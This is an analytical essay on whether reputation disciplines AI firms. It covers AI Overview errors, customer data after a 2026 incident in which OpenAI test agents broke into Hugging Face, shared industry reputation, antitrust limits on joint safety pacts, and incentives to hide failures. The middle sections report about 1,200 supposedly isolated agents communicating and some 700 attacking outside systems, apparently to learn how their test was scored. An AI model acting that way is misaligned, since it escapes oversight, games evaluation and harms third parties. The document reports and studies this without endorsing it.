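Even a small error rate produces many wrong answers on a service this large. Overviews appeared on 13.7% of the trending searches. If that rate held for all searches, a billion searches would produce 137 million overviews, and a 9% error rate would make about 12 million of them wrong. The true number per billion searches is probably lower, because SimpleQA's questions are harder than most searches, but Google handles billions of searches a day.

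### Absurd errors and plausible ones

The advice to eat rocks became famous because it was obviously wrong. It probably hurt nobody, and it may have helped some users by warning them that AI overviews can fail.

A plausible error has the opposite effects. In the health study, one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave. In the broadcasters' study, a Gemini answer about a change in British law wrongly described a ban on selling and supplying disposable vapes as a ban on buying them. Few readers would question either answer, and someone who acted on one might never learn that it was wrong.

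On average, therefore, absurd errors probably reduce trust in a service more, while plausible errors do more harm. But a plausible error that is discovered may reduce trust more than an absurd one, because readers can infer that they have missed others. Deloitte's client saw this risk in the faulty references.

The plausible errors in these cases came to light because somebody already knew the truth. The BBC knew what its headline had said, Crawford knew which books she had written, and the Munich publisher knew that it was not running a scam. Each also had a way to make the firm respond, through a large audience, a journalist or a court. Most patients who look up a test result don't already know what it means and have no such way to make a firm respond.

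Patients relied on a newspaper to find such errors. In January 2026, Google removed its AI overviews for two searches about the normal range of liver tests after a *Guardian* investigation, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). One complaint was that the overviews ignored factors such as age and sex, which affect what counts as normal, so a patient with a worrying result could have concluded that it was fine. Slightly reworded searches could still bring up an overview, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

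### Did people stop trusting the service?

The evidence from these cases does not show that the errors made people use or trust Google, Apple, the BBC or Deloitte less. The audits of AI Overviews tested the answers and did not measure whether users' trust in Google had changed. The 42% in the BBC's survey were predicting how they would react.

DCMS's *Value of BBC News* (2025), from the British government's culture department, reports research that began about a month after Apple withdrew its summaries. It found that 57% of adults were satisfied with the quality of news coverage in the United Kingdom. But that figure covers all British news, not the BBC alone, and one survey cannot show whether opinion had changed. The known consequences for Deloitte are the refund, the corrections and an apology, which are small for a firm whose global network employs about 312,000 people. They do not show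 whether Australian officials now trust its reports less.

Google's AI Overviews spread from seven countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories in 2025, and the company's advertising revenue kept rising, as Xu and colleagues note. This is weak evidence that trust survived, since people who use Google by habit may keep using it after their trust has fallen. Trust and use are more closely linked when people have to choose a service. In a 2026 survey covering 27 markets, people used chatbots for news more often in the markets where they trusted them more, and this link was much stronger than for social media. According to The Decoder, the researchers' explanation is that people turn to a chatbot for news deliberately but often come across news on social media by accident.

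The experiment on clicks is slightly better evidence of what users think of the overviews. Overviews reduced clicks on the ordinary results by 38%, but if the errors had made people wary, they would probably have opened those results more often to check. Users did not report being more satisfied with their searches, although Google had said in its 2024 post that overviews made people happier with the results. So people seem to accept the summaries without liking search any better.

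## Do customers leave AI firms after a safety failure?

The closest thing so far to a test of this question began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI admitted responsibility the same month. Its business customers could easily switch, but according to monthly figures from Ramp, a corporate card company, a slightly larger share of businesses paid OpenAI in October than before the break-in.

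That rules out a mass departure, but changes to prices, products and data rules in the same months could have hidden a modest loss.

### What happened, and when customers could have known

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated the OpenAI/Hugging Face hacking incident, focusing on 7 to 13 July. Two of its staff and a contractor from another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and METR thought they attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI scored it. UNDEF, an Argentine defence university, reposted METR's August report as *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*.

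The public learned of this in stages. Hugging Face first said that it had detected an intrusion, probably by an AI agent acting on its own, but did not know whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI said that two of its models were responsible, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it was still testing (Associated Press, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, 2026). Eight days later, *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other* (Moon, 2026) reported that other services had been victims too. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report showing that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs (Sabin, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, 2026).

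Reputation needs five conditions to discipline a firm, and four of them held fairly well. People saw the failure, OpenAI accepted that its models had caused it, customers could leave, and the company presumably cared about its future sales. The fifth did not hold, because the main victim was Hugging Face rather than the businesses that pay OpenAI.

Customers also had some reason to excuse OpenAI. The break-in happened during a test for which the company had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards, so it was weaker evidence about the product they were buying than a failure in ordinary use would have been. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent", according to *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). But Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told the Associated Press that describing the models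 as acting on their own shifted some of the blame away from OpenAI, since people had decided to switch off the safeguards. Customers who accept the "rogue AI" account may blame the technology more than the firm.

### What businesses paid for, month by month

The table gives the share of American businesses in Ramp's data that paid each AI firm. Ramp counts a business as a customer if it made any payment to the firm during the month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*).

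| Month in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 39.5% | 41.0% | 1.5 |
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% | 2.9 |
| July (break-in and admission) | 39.7% | 43.5% | 3.8 |
| August | 39.8% | 43.8% | 4.0 |
| September | about 40.6% | about 43.7% | 3.1 |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% | 4.2 |

The May figures come from Ramp Economics Lab's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026), and the June figures come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* covers July, and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) covers August. The October figures come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026). The September figures follow from the changes he reports for October.

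July is a poor month to look for an effect because OpenAI made its admission on the 21st, and a business that had already paid that month counts as a customer even if it cancelled the next day. In August, the first full month after the news, OpenAI's share rose by 0.09 points. It rose by about 0.8 points in September, its best month in the table, just after the report on missed warnings.

Press coverage in August made OpenAI look stronger than these figures do. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) gave the July shares as almost 44% and around 40%, which match Ramp's 43.5% and 39.7%, but said that OpenAI was now growing faster than Anthropic. In Ramp's monthly figures, Anthropic gained more in both July and August, and OpenAI grew faster only in September.

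Anthropic's lead over OpenAI grew by 1.4 points in June, before the break-in, then by 0.9 points in July and 0.2 in August. Anthropic's growth was more likely already slowing for reasons of its own, because attributing the whole change to the break-in would imply that it helped OpenAI, which is hard to believe.

The figures could still hide a small loss. If OpenAI would have gained 2.4 points between June and October without the break-in, as Anthropic did, its share would have reached 41.9%. On that rough estimate, the break-in reduced its share by 1.3 points, or about 3% of its business customers. The assumption favors the idea that customers punished OpenAI, since its share had not grown in the two months before. Even so, 3% is far below the roughly 42% of customers that a failure had to drive away in the invented launch decision for monthly testing to be worth its cost.

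Figures from before May are not comparable with later ones, because Ramp changed its method. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* put the April shares at 34.4% for Anthropic and 32.3% for OpenAI, and many outlets reported that Anthropic had taken the lead. Under the new method, Ramp's reported changes for May imply April shares of about 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI, so OpenAI was probably still ahead. The revision moved OpenAI's share by more than any event of 2026 seems to have.

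### Why easy switching may hide a loss

Ramp's count misses customers who reduced their spending without stopping. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52% of businesses that paid either OpenAI or Anthropic paid both. Given the April shares, this means about 23% of all businesses paid both firms, 12% paid only Anthropic and 10% paid only OpenAI. Roughly seven in ten of OpenAI's business customers therefore already had an account with its main rival.

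Those customers can switch with almost no expense or effort. A software team alarmed by the break-in could move its work to Anthropic's models the same afternoon and keep a few OpenAI subscriptions, and Ramp would still count its employer as a customer of both. These conditions are close to ideal for reputation to keep firms careful, because customers can leave quickly and in part. But the share of businesses paying each firm is the wrong measure of their reaction, because it misses these partial moves.

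Spending is a better measure, and it doesn't show businesses leaving OpenAI either. In October they spent 2.1% more than in September on OpenAI's tokens, the units of text by which firms charge for heavy use of a model. Spending on Anthropic's tokens rose 0.5%, according to Kharazian. In July businesses spent more on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, than on Anthropic's flagship, Fable 5. Price may explain that, since Fable cost roughly twice as much. Ramp took Fable's slow sales as a sign that most buyers did not think better performance was worth the extra money.

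Customers could also leave by switching to open models, whose weights anyone can download. Hugging Face itself used a Chinese model to fight off the intrusion. The share of AI-buying businesses that used platforms offering open models rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June, then to 6.1% in July and 6.4% in August. It grew at about the same pace before and after the break-in, and Ramp found that 85.8% of the businesses on these platforms also paid OpenAI.

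### What else changed that summer

Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic released a new model, Opus 5, on 24 July, three days after OpenAI's admission. A business that moved to Anthropic in the last week of July may have wanted the new model, been concerned about its old supplier, or both. GPT-5.6 was also new, and developers liked it. Anthropic's best model had only recently come back on sale after the US government briefly blocked it.

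Anthropic told users of its Fable model that it would keep their data for 30 days. Kitson reports that Ramp economist Ara Kharazian named strict data requirements and cost as reasons for the model's weak sales. So some buyers apparently did hold a firm's conduct against it, though their complaint was about their own data.

The average price of a million tokens also fell, by Ramp's measure, dropping 41% between March and early September, from $1.15 to $0.68. The heaviest spenders, the top 1% of firms, cut their AI spending per employee by 9.7% in August. This may not have been a reaction to the break-in, since the figure covers spending on all AI firms, and Ramp pointed to price cuts and engineers' holidays as explanations. By October the same group was spending more than before, a median of $10,200 per employee each month.

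Ramp's sample is also skewed towards technology companies, and it misses large corporations that use other systems, such as American Express. It undercounts Google because many businesses get Gemini with their subscription to Google's office software. If cautious buyers such as banks, hospitals and public bodies reacted more strongly to the break-in than start-ups did, Ramp's data could easily miss it.

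### OpenAI's flat revenue

The best evidence for a delayed cost is that OpenAI's total revenue seems to have stopped growing. It was about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that *Fortune* summarised in December 2026. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Revenue could look flat partly because of confusion over a $70 billion figure that circulated in September. Axios reported in October that this figure counted sales through partners in full, so the $20 billion gap is a difference in accounting and not evidence that customers left.

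If a firm's revenue stops growing two months after a scandal, large customers may have let contracts lapse or held back new projects. After CrowdStrike's outage, existing customers stayed loyal but new sales fell. But falling prices would also stop revenue from growing. Kharazian reports that the average token price fell by 21% in a single month in the autumn, and a firm whose prices fall that much has to sell 27% more tokens to keep its token revenue level. Kharazian (2026), in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, had warned in early October that cheaper models would threaten the growth of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Since cheaper models threatened both firms, flat revenue at one of them is weak evidence of a damaged reputation.

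In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the sample, and most of them are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Ramp's adoption figures count every business equally, however much it spends, so a few hundred departures from the top group could cost OpenAI a large part of its business revenue while lowering its share of customers by less than a percentage point.

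These heavy users are also the customers best able to judge a security failure, and most buy from several suppliers. If they had acted together, they could have done to OpenAI something like what browser makers did to DigiNotar, but the spending figures show no sign that they did.

### SpaceXAI grew despite Grok's scandals

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had the worst public record of the large American AI firms and the fastest growth. Its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in posts on X in July 2025. Around the turn of the year, users got it to produce sexualised images of real women, and in some cases of children, leading to investigations in several countries. Yet the share of businesses paying the company rose from about 3% in June 2026 to 4% in July and 6.3% in October, with 2.2 points of that gain in the last month.

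Kharazian attributes SpaceXAI's growth to good coding tools, a popular agent and a lot of computing power. The growth started from a small base, and Anthropic still has seven times as many business customers. Nobody knows how fast SpaceXAI would have grown without the scandals. Some companies probably refuse to consider it, and they do not appear in any figure.

Most of the people harmed by Grok's images were not customers, and certainly not the companies buying coding tools. A finance director choosing a programming assistant can reasonably think that Grok's behaviour on a social network has no bearing on the quality of its code. The break-in at Hugging Face also harmed outsiders, while the product still worked for paying customers.

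SpaceX warned in its share prospectus that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes bring heightened risks, including reputational damage and a backlash from users or advertisers, according to a passage quoted in a forum discussion under newsomix9xl (2026). Lawyers include such warnings to protect a company from lawsuits, so the passage doesn't prove that SpaceX was worried, but it does show that the company had identified the risk to its reputation and went on selling the modes.

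### Consumers and the Pentagon dispute

Consumers had started to spread out across AI services before the break-in. The drop in ChatGPT's market share to below half that Hale reported came at least five weeks before OpenAI's admission, while ChatGPT was still gaining users. Anyone who looked only at market share in the autumn might have blamed the break-in for a decline that had begun earlier.

The sharpest consumer reaction of the year followed a policy decision rather than an accident. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted Anthropic to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Within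 hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

TechCrunch reported estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before, while downloads of Anthropic's app, Claude, rose by 51%. Claude reached the top of Apple's US app chart. On 2 March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added wording to the contract about surveillance of Americans. Fear for its reputation seems to have changed OpenAI's conduct within days.

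The one-day jump in uninstalls does not show how many people left for good, and deleting an app does not cancel a subscription. Businesses are easier to follow. By Ramp's older method, Anthropic's share rose by more than six points in March, to about 30.6%. OpenAI's share that month was about 35.2%, only 1.6 points below its December peak, so most of the businesses that started paying Anthropic in March cannot have left OpenAI. OpenAI lost a further 2.9 points in April. Ramp's newsletter lists "policy stances", product updates and billing changes among the reasons customers turn against one of the two firms.

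Anthropic was also ahead of OpenAI among new customers before the dispute. By February, about 70% of first-time buyers choosing between the two firms picked Anthropic, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026).

The dispute probably provoked a stronger reaction than the break-in because it involved a deliberate choice by OpenAI. Users who thought the company had abandoned a principle could feel betrayed, whereas agents escaping from a test looked more like an accident. A rival had also just publicly refused similar terms, so protesting users had an obvious alternative. After the break-in, no large competitor stood out as the safe alternative, and companies that wanted AI agents still needed a supplier.

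Anthropic's refusal also shows that a firm can have different reputations with different audiences. It made the company more attractive to many consumers but led the government to treat it as an unreliable supplier. Wanting a good reputation doesn't tell a firm in that position what to do. The firm will tend to favour the audience that pays most or can do it the most damage, which may be a government that wants fewer restrictions. Anthropic gave up federal business to keep its limits, which suggests that its leaders considered more than the next contract, although they may also have expected the refusal to win customers elsewhere.

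### What a clean test would need

Economists usually measure the cost of a scandal with an event study, which looks at how share prices move around the news, as researchers did for Arthur Andersen's clients. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's chatbot, Bard, contained a factual error, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. But Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, so investors may have been reacting to the competition as much as to the mistake. Event studies also measure investors' expectations rather than customers' behavior.

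An event study of the break-in was not possible because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed on a stock exchange that summer. The method would have failed anyway, because it needs a single date on which the news was a surprise, and the staged disclosures produced at least four.

Data on individual customers would work better. Many businesses buy software on contracts whose renewal dates were set long before the break-in became known. If OpenAI customers whose contracts expired in the four weeks after 21 July renewed less often, or for less money, than those whose contracts expired in the four weeks before, the news would be a plausible cause. Anthropic's renewals in the same weeks would show how much of the difference came from holidays and falling prices. OpenAI has its own renewal records but no reason to publish them.

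Ramp could run a simpler test with its own payments data. It can see which companies were paying Hugging Face before July, and these had the most reason to feel threatened because their supplier was the target. Comparing their later spending on OpenAI with that of similar companies would show whether customers punish a firm when the harm reaches one of their suppliers. It would miss any loss of trust that all customers shared. The comparison would also have to use spending and count new customers separately from old ones, because new customers could hide departures. If 2% of OpenAI's business customers had left because of the break-in, its share would have fallen by only 0.8 points, no more than it gained in September.

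## Does one AI firm's failure cost the others?

Most businesses kept paying OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but other people react to failures too. In November 2026 American voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 cases, and such votes affect careful AI companies as much as careless ones. When people judge a whole industry at once, its members share a collective reputation, and one firm's failure can harm all of them. This harm seems to reach AI firms mainly through voters and lawmakers, though nobody knows how much of it comes from safety failures.

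### How firms come to share a reputation

The economist Jean Tirole was the first to model collective reputation formally, in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, a 1993 working paper that became a journal article in 1996. In his model, a group's reputation matters when outsiders know a little about each member and infer the rest from what they know about the group. The group's reputation would not matter if outsiders saw everything each member had done, because they would judge members one by one, and no member would gain by protecting the group's reputation if outsiders saw nothing.

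In Tirole's model, a buyer meets a different supplier in each period and offers it either an important job or a minor one. Some suppliers are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest cheat when it is profitable. The buyer only sometimes finds out that a supplier has cheated before. If most suppliers are honest, buyers trust any supplier not known to have cheated, so a clean record is worth keeping. If most cheat, buyers suspect even those with clean records, and honesty earns too little to be worthwhile.

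Tirole then supposes that cheating becomes unusually profitable for a single period, so every supplier open to temptation cheats. Because these suppliers now have bad records, they have less to lose and keep cheating. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but buyers cannot tell them from the others, so honesty is not profitable for them either. If suppliers leave the market slowly enough, the group never recovers, and a one-period crackdown has no lasting effect. Tirole offers this as an example and does not claim it holds generally.

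Tirole applied his theory to corruption in a society and to the quality of one firm's products. A carmaker whose workers share its reputation can dismiss a careless worker, but an AI company has no such control over its rivals.

The invented firm deciding whether to test its updates shows how sharing a reputation weakens the reason to be careful. It earned $100m a month, and it tested because an extra 1% chance of losing 60% of its customers for two years outweighed the $10m it could save by skipping the tests.

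Suppose there are five such firms and customers cannot tell them apart. The same number of customers leave after a failure, but the departures are spread across all five firms, so each loses 12% of its customers, which costs it $288m over two years. The table shows one firm's expected monthly gain or loss compared with a month in which all five test.

| | The other four test | The other four skip testing |
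|---|---|---|
| This firm tests | $0 | −$11.5m |
| This firm skips testing | +$7.1m | −$4.4m |

Each firm is $7.1m better off skipping testing, whatever the others do, but when all five skip it, each ends up $4.4m worse off than if all had tested. Fishermen who share a fishery face the same problem, because each keeps all of any extra catch but bears only part of the damage to the stock.

### Chemical firms after Bhopal

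On 3 December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) tested whether an accident at one American chemical firm hurt the others. They tracked the share prices of other firms with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone. They excluded Bhopal as too extreme.

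Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the share value of other firms in the same branch of the industry by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the end of 1989, the loss was about 1.1%, roughly what the firm that had the accident lost on average over the whole study period. After 1989, the effect on other firms was negligible. The pre-Bhopal figure is the least reliable, because only about 4% of the data come from that period. The pattern also held when Barnett and King allowed for memories of the disaster fading with time.

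Insurers, like investors, grouped chemical firms together after Bhopal. One broker complained that underwriters had "an excuse to say no" to any business connected with chemicals.

In late 1989 the chemical industry's American trade association introduced Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices covering pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours. Firms gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. Barnett and King found that the harm an accident did to other firms shrank mainly when the accident happened at a member firm. But members were no better protected than non-members from other firms' accidents, so firms that stayed out shared the benefit without the expense.

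The recovery of the industry's reputation does not show that its firms had become cleaner. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tracked toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. Members of Responsible Care improved no faster than non-members, and on some estimates more slowly. Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to be members. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members graded their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

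The effect on accidents may be different. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Its main estimate is that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by 69.3%, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. A second method gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15% if the starting rate was the same. The main estimate assumes that regulators' pressure over pollution influenced which firms joined but had no separate effect on accidents. Even the smaller estimate is an improvement, though, and the two studies may both be right. Journalists report explosions, while few people follow a plant's yearly emissions, so firms that feared for a shared reputation had more reason to prevent explosions.

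### Why the nuclear operators did better

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. By December the American nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. They gave it real authority because they recognised that any one utility's actions affected all of them, as NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* explains. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is the federal regulator.)

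The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling gave the fullest description of INPO's methods in 2011, when it considered whether oil companies should copy them. A team of about 20, many on loan from other utilities, spends two weeks at each site every two years. INPO then grades the site from 1, the best, to 5, which triggers a shutdown. Once a year its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reads out every grade. An executive whose plant scored 4 has to explain the grade then and there.

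The grades affect how utility chiefs feel, and also what their companies pay for insurance, because the industry's mutual insurer charges plants with better grades less. INPO also reports serious problems to the NRC, which can close a plant. In the mid-1980s, INPO's inspectors found workers asleep on the job at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC ordered a shutdown, an industry panel condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several of the owner's top executives lost their jobs.

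American nuclear plants have since become more reliable. In the 1980s a typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible power and shut down automatically about seven times a year. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that output later reached about 91% and that the average reactor had no automatic shutdowns. These figures come from James Ellis, who ran INPO, and there was no comparison group of plants outside it. INPO was also not the only possible cause of the improvement, because federal regulation continued throughout and utilities earn more when reactors run without interruption. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has said that some inspections lacked rigour and has questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

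The utilities set up INPO because they feared for their shared reputation. INPO never publishes its grades, so the public can't use them to see which plants are careful. Pressure from other executives, the insurer and the regulator keeps a weak plant's managers in line. Responsible Care had much less of this pressure behind it.

### Does distrust follow customers to the next provider?

Investors and insurers may group firms together for financial reasons. Annabelle Roberts, a marketing researcher at the University of Texas, and two colleagues studied whether ordinary people do the same. McCombs School of Business' *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust* summarises their 21 studies of nearly 12,000 people. In ten studies, participants exchanged money with a partner online and later decided whether to trust a different one. In the rest, they read about situations such as asking a colleague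 to keep a secret, learned how it turned out, and rated how much they would trust someone else in a similar position.

One bad experience reduced people's willingness to trust the next person about twice as much as one good experience raised it. This was partly because being cheated feels bad and people want to avoid a repeat, and partly because they took the first partner's behavior as a sign of how people in general behave. On this evidence, a passenger let down by one driver will be warier of the next.

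The effect disappeared when the partner was an algorithm, and participants' trust did not fall even when the algorithm kept all their money. Roberts argues that this is because people do not see dealings with algorithms as social and so do not group AI agents together. That would be good news for careful AI firms, but the studies used simple money games and tested trust in individuals rather than organisations. People may excuse a program and still blame the executives who released it, as users do when they feel betrayed by a company. If so, distrust would spread between AI companies more easily when a scandal involves a human decision than when it looks like a malfunction.

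### Is the public angry about AI's failures?

Americans hold a poor opinion of AI. AP-NORC's poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of adults held that view, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. A September Quinnipiac survey it discusses found 73% of respondents somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026), which drew on surveys in Europe and America, reports that people also distrust the technology executives who promote AI.

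Older polls suggest that much of the public's distrust of AI predates July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. The rise came around the time ChatGPT became popular, three years before the break-in. *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers* (Trent, 2026) argues that the public treats AI as a single category, and that headlines about AI "going rogue" lead people to see one laboratory's mistake as a property of the technology. This is plausible, but polls taken only after an event cannot show what it changed.

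General questions about concern over AI also don't separate people's different worries. A person who fears for her job, dislikes AI-generated pictures or distrusts billionaires gives the same answer as one who has read about escaped agents. Asking the same people about each company by name, before and after a failure, would give better evidence. If trust in Anthropic and Google fell along with trust in OpenAI after an OpenAI failure, the firms would be sharing a reputation.

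The votes on data centres are even harder to interpret. Pandey (2026), in *AI's four colliding crises*, notes that two prominent politicians linked to the facilities, Senator Jon Husted of Ohio and Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, also lost their seats in the midterm elections. Pandey treats this political backlash separately from the industry's safety scares, its falling share prices and the scandals around its leaders, though all of these came in the same autumn. Share prices therefore cannot be used to measure the effect of the safety failures. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, fell 13% in the week its founder left as chief executive, and his departure had nothing to do with AI escaping control.

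It would be a mistake to count the whole 40-to-1 vote as punishment for unsafe AI. People who live near a planned data centre usually object to its demand for electricity and water, the noise, and the prospect of higher power bills. Local opposition also began long before the break-in. Data Center Watch, which tracks such campaigns, estimated that opponents had blocked or delayed $64bn of American projects between May 2024 and March 2025. The summer's incidents may still have contributed to the vote, because people who already distrust an industry are less willing to put up with the drawbacks of its projects.

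Whatever their reasons, voters could not spare the careful companies. They could only accept or refuse a data centre, whose computers may serve several AI firms, whereas a business that distrusts OpenAI can buy from Anthropic. Governments also often treat all firms in an industry alike, because a single rule is easier to administer and they cannot always tell who is at fault. Barnett and King give the example of toxic waste dumps in the United States, where the government charged all chemical producers for the clean-up because it could not establish which companies had filled the dumps. AI firms may soon face similar treatment, since Democrats planned a series of AI bills for January 2027, when they take control of Congress.

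### When a rival's failure helps

One firm's failure can also send customers to its rivals. If customers can tell the five invented firms apart, the 60% who leave the careless one may split evenly among the other four. Each rival then gains 15% more customers for two years, worth $360m. If customers blame the technology instead, the same failure costs each rival $288m.

Earlier failures have produced both reactions. Customers of Arthur Andersen and DigiNotar moved to competitors because they still needed the service and an authority had identified the firm at fault. But when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors' shares fell by more than the recalling company's own, according to research that Barnett and King cite. Investors apparently expected the recall to make buyers or regulators warier of American cars in general.

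AI firms have seen at least one clear gain of this kind, when downloads of Claude jumped after OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon in February 2026. The Hugging Face break-in produced no comparable movement in the market shares of OpenAI's rivals. A company can also experience both effects, winning customers from a disgraced competitor and then losing more than it gained if lawmakers restrict the whole industry.

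If careful firms do gain from rivals' failures, that is an argument against joint safety programmes. Firms that compete on safety have a reason to show how they differ, but a common code can hide the differences because every member can point to the same certificate. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen". Companies with poor safety practices then have the most to gain by joining, which fits King and Lenox's finding that dirtier chemical firms were more likely to belong to their industry's programme.

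### Joint action and the law against it

In the table of payoffs, each of the five firms is $4.4m a month better off if all of them test than if none do, but none has a reason to start alone. An agreement to test could solve this problem if someone checked that the firms kept to it. Senior employees of several AI laboratories described a similar problem in July 2026, when they wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked governments to help.

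On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together and put more effort into safety. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind agreed the same day. Six days later four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California on behalf of all subscribers. They allege that the competitors made an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

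The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own for safety. They object to the companies agreeing to do so, which they call a "shortcut" that replaces "individual accountability" with "collective restraint" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). In effect, they argue that separate reputations keep firms more careful than a shared promise would.

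The plaintiffs still have to prove that there was an agreement. Under American law, competitors can act alike or publicly support the same idea without having agreed to anything. If the plaintiffs do prove an agreement, good intentions may not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Courts are generally more tolerant of shared technical standards than of agreements to produce less, so rival laboratories that exchanged reports of dangerous behaviour or adopted the same tests would probably run less legal risk than rivals that agreed to delay their models.

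Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the firms need not wait for an exemption to begin. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Without an exemption or guidance, a firm's lawyers may advise it to stay out of talks that would be legal.

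Antitrust law weakened the chemical industry's programme because it often limits how far competitors can penalise one another for breaking a joint code. Nuclear utilities had an easier time because they mostly served separate regions and competed little. Ellis's *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015) adds that they used almost identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect. When the oil industry considered copying INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* noted that collective action raises more antitrust concerns among competing oil companies than among regulated utilities. AI companies resemble the oil companies more than the utilities, since they compete for the same customers and guard their training methods closely.

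At the end of September, President Trump announced that leading AI executives had agreed to a voluntary safety accord, though he had earlier rejected calls for regulation. The government's involvement may make it easier for the companies to talk to one another. But the chemical industry's Responsible Care program was also voluntary, and its members cut their toxic emissions no faster than firms that never joined.

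## Does the wish to look trustworthy lead firms to hide their failures?

A failure hurts a firm's reputation only if people learn about it. A firm that wants to protect its reputation can try to have fewer failures or hide more of them, and hiding them is often cheaper. In 2026 OpenAI said nothing about one incident until Reuters reported it, and took four weeks to warn the Australian government about another. Firms also can't report failures they haven't found, and AI firms missed some for months because nobody had searched for them.

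### When silence is cheaper than care

The invented AI firm spent $10m a month on testing because skipping the tests would have added an expected loss of $14.4m. Suppose it could instead spend $1m a month on lawyers and strict confidentiality agreements, so that only one failure in four became public. The expected loss from skipping the tests would fall to $3.6m. Secrecy would then cost the firm $4.6m a month, less than half the cost of testing, so it would stop testing, and the public would suffer more failures while hearing about fewer.

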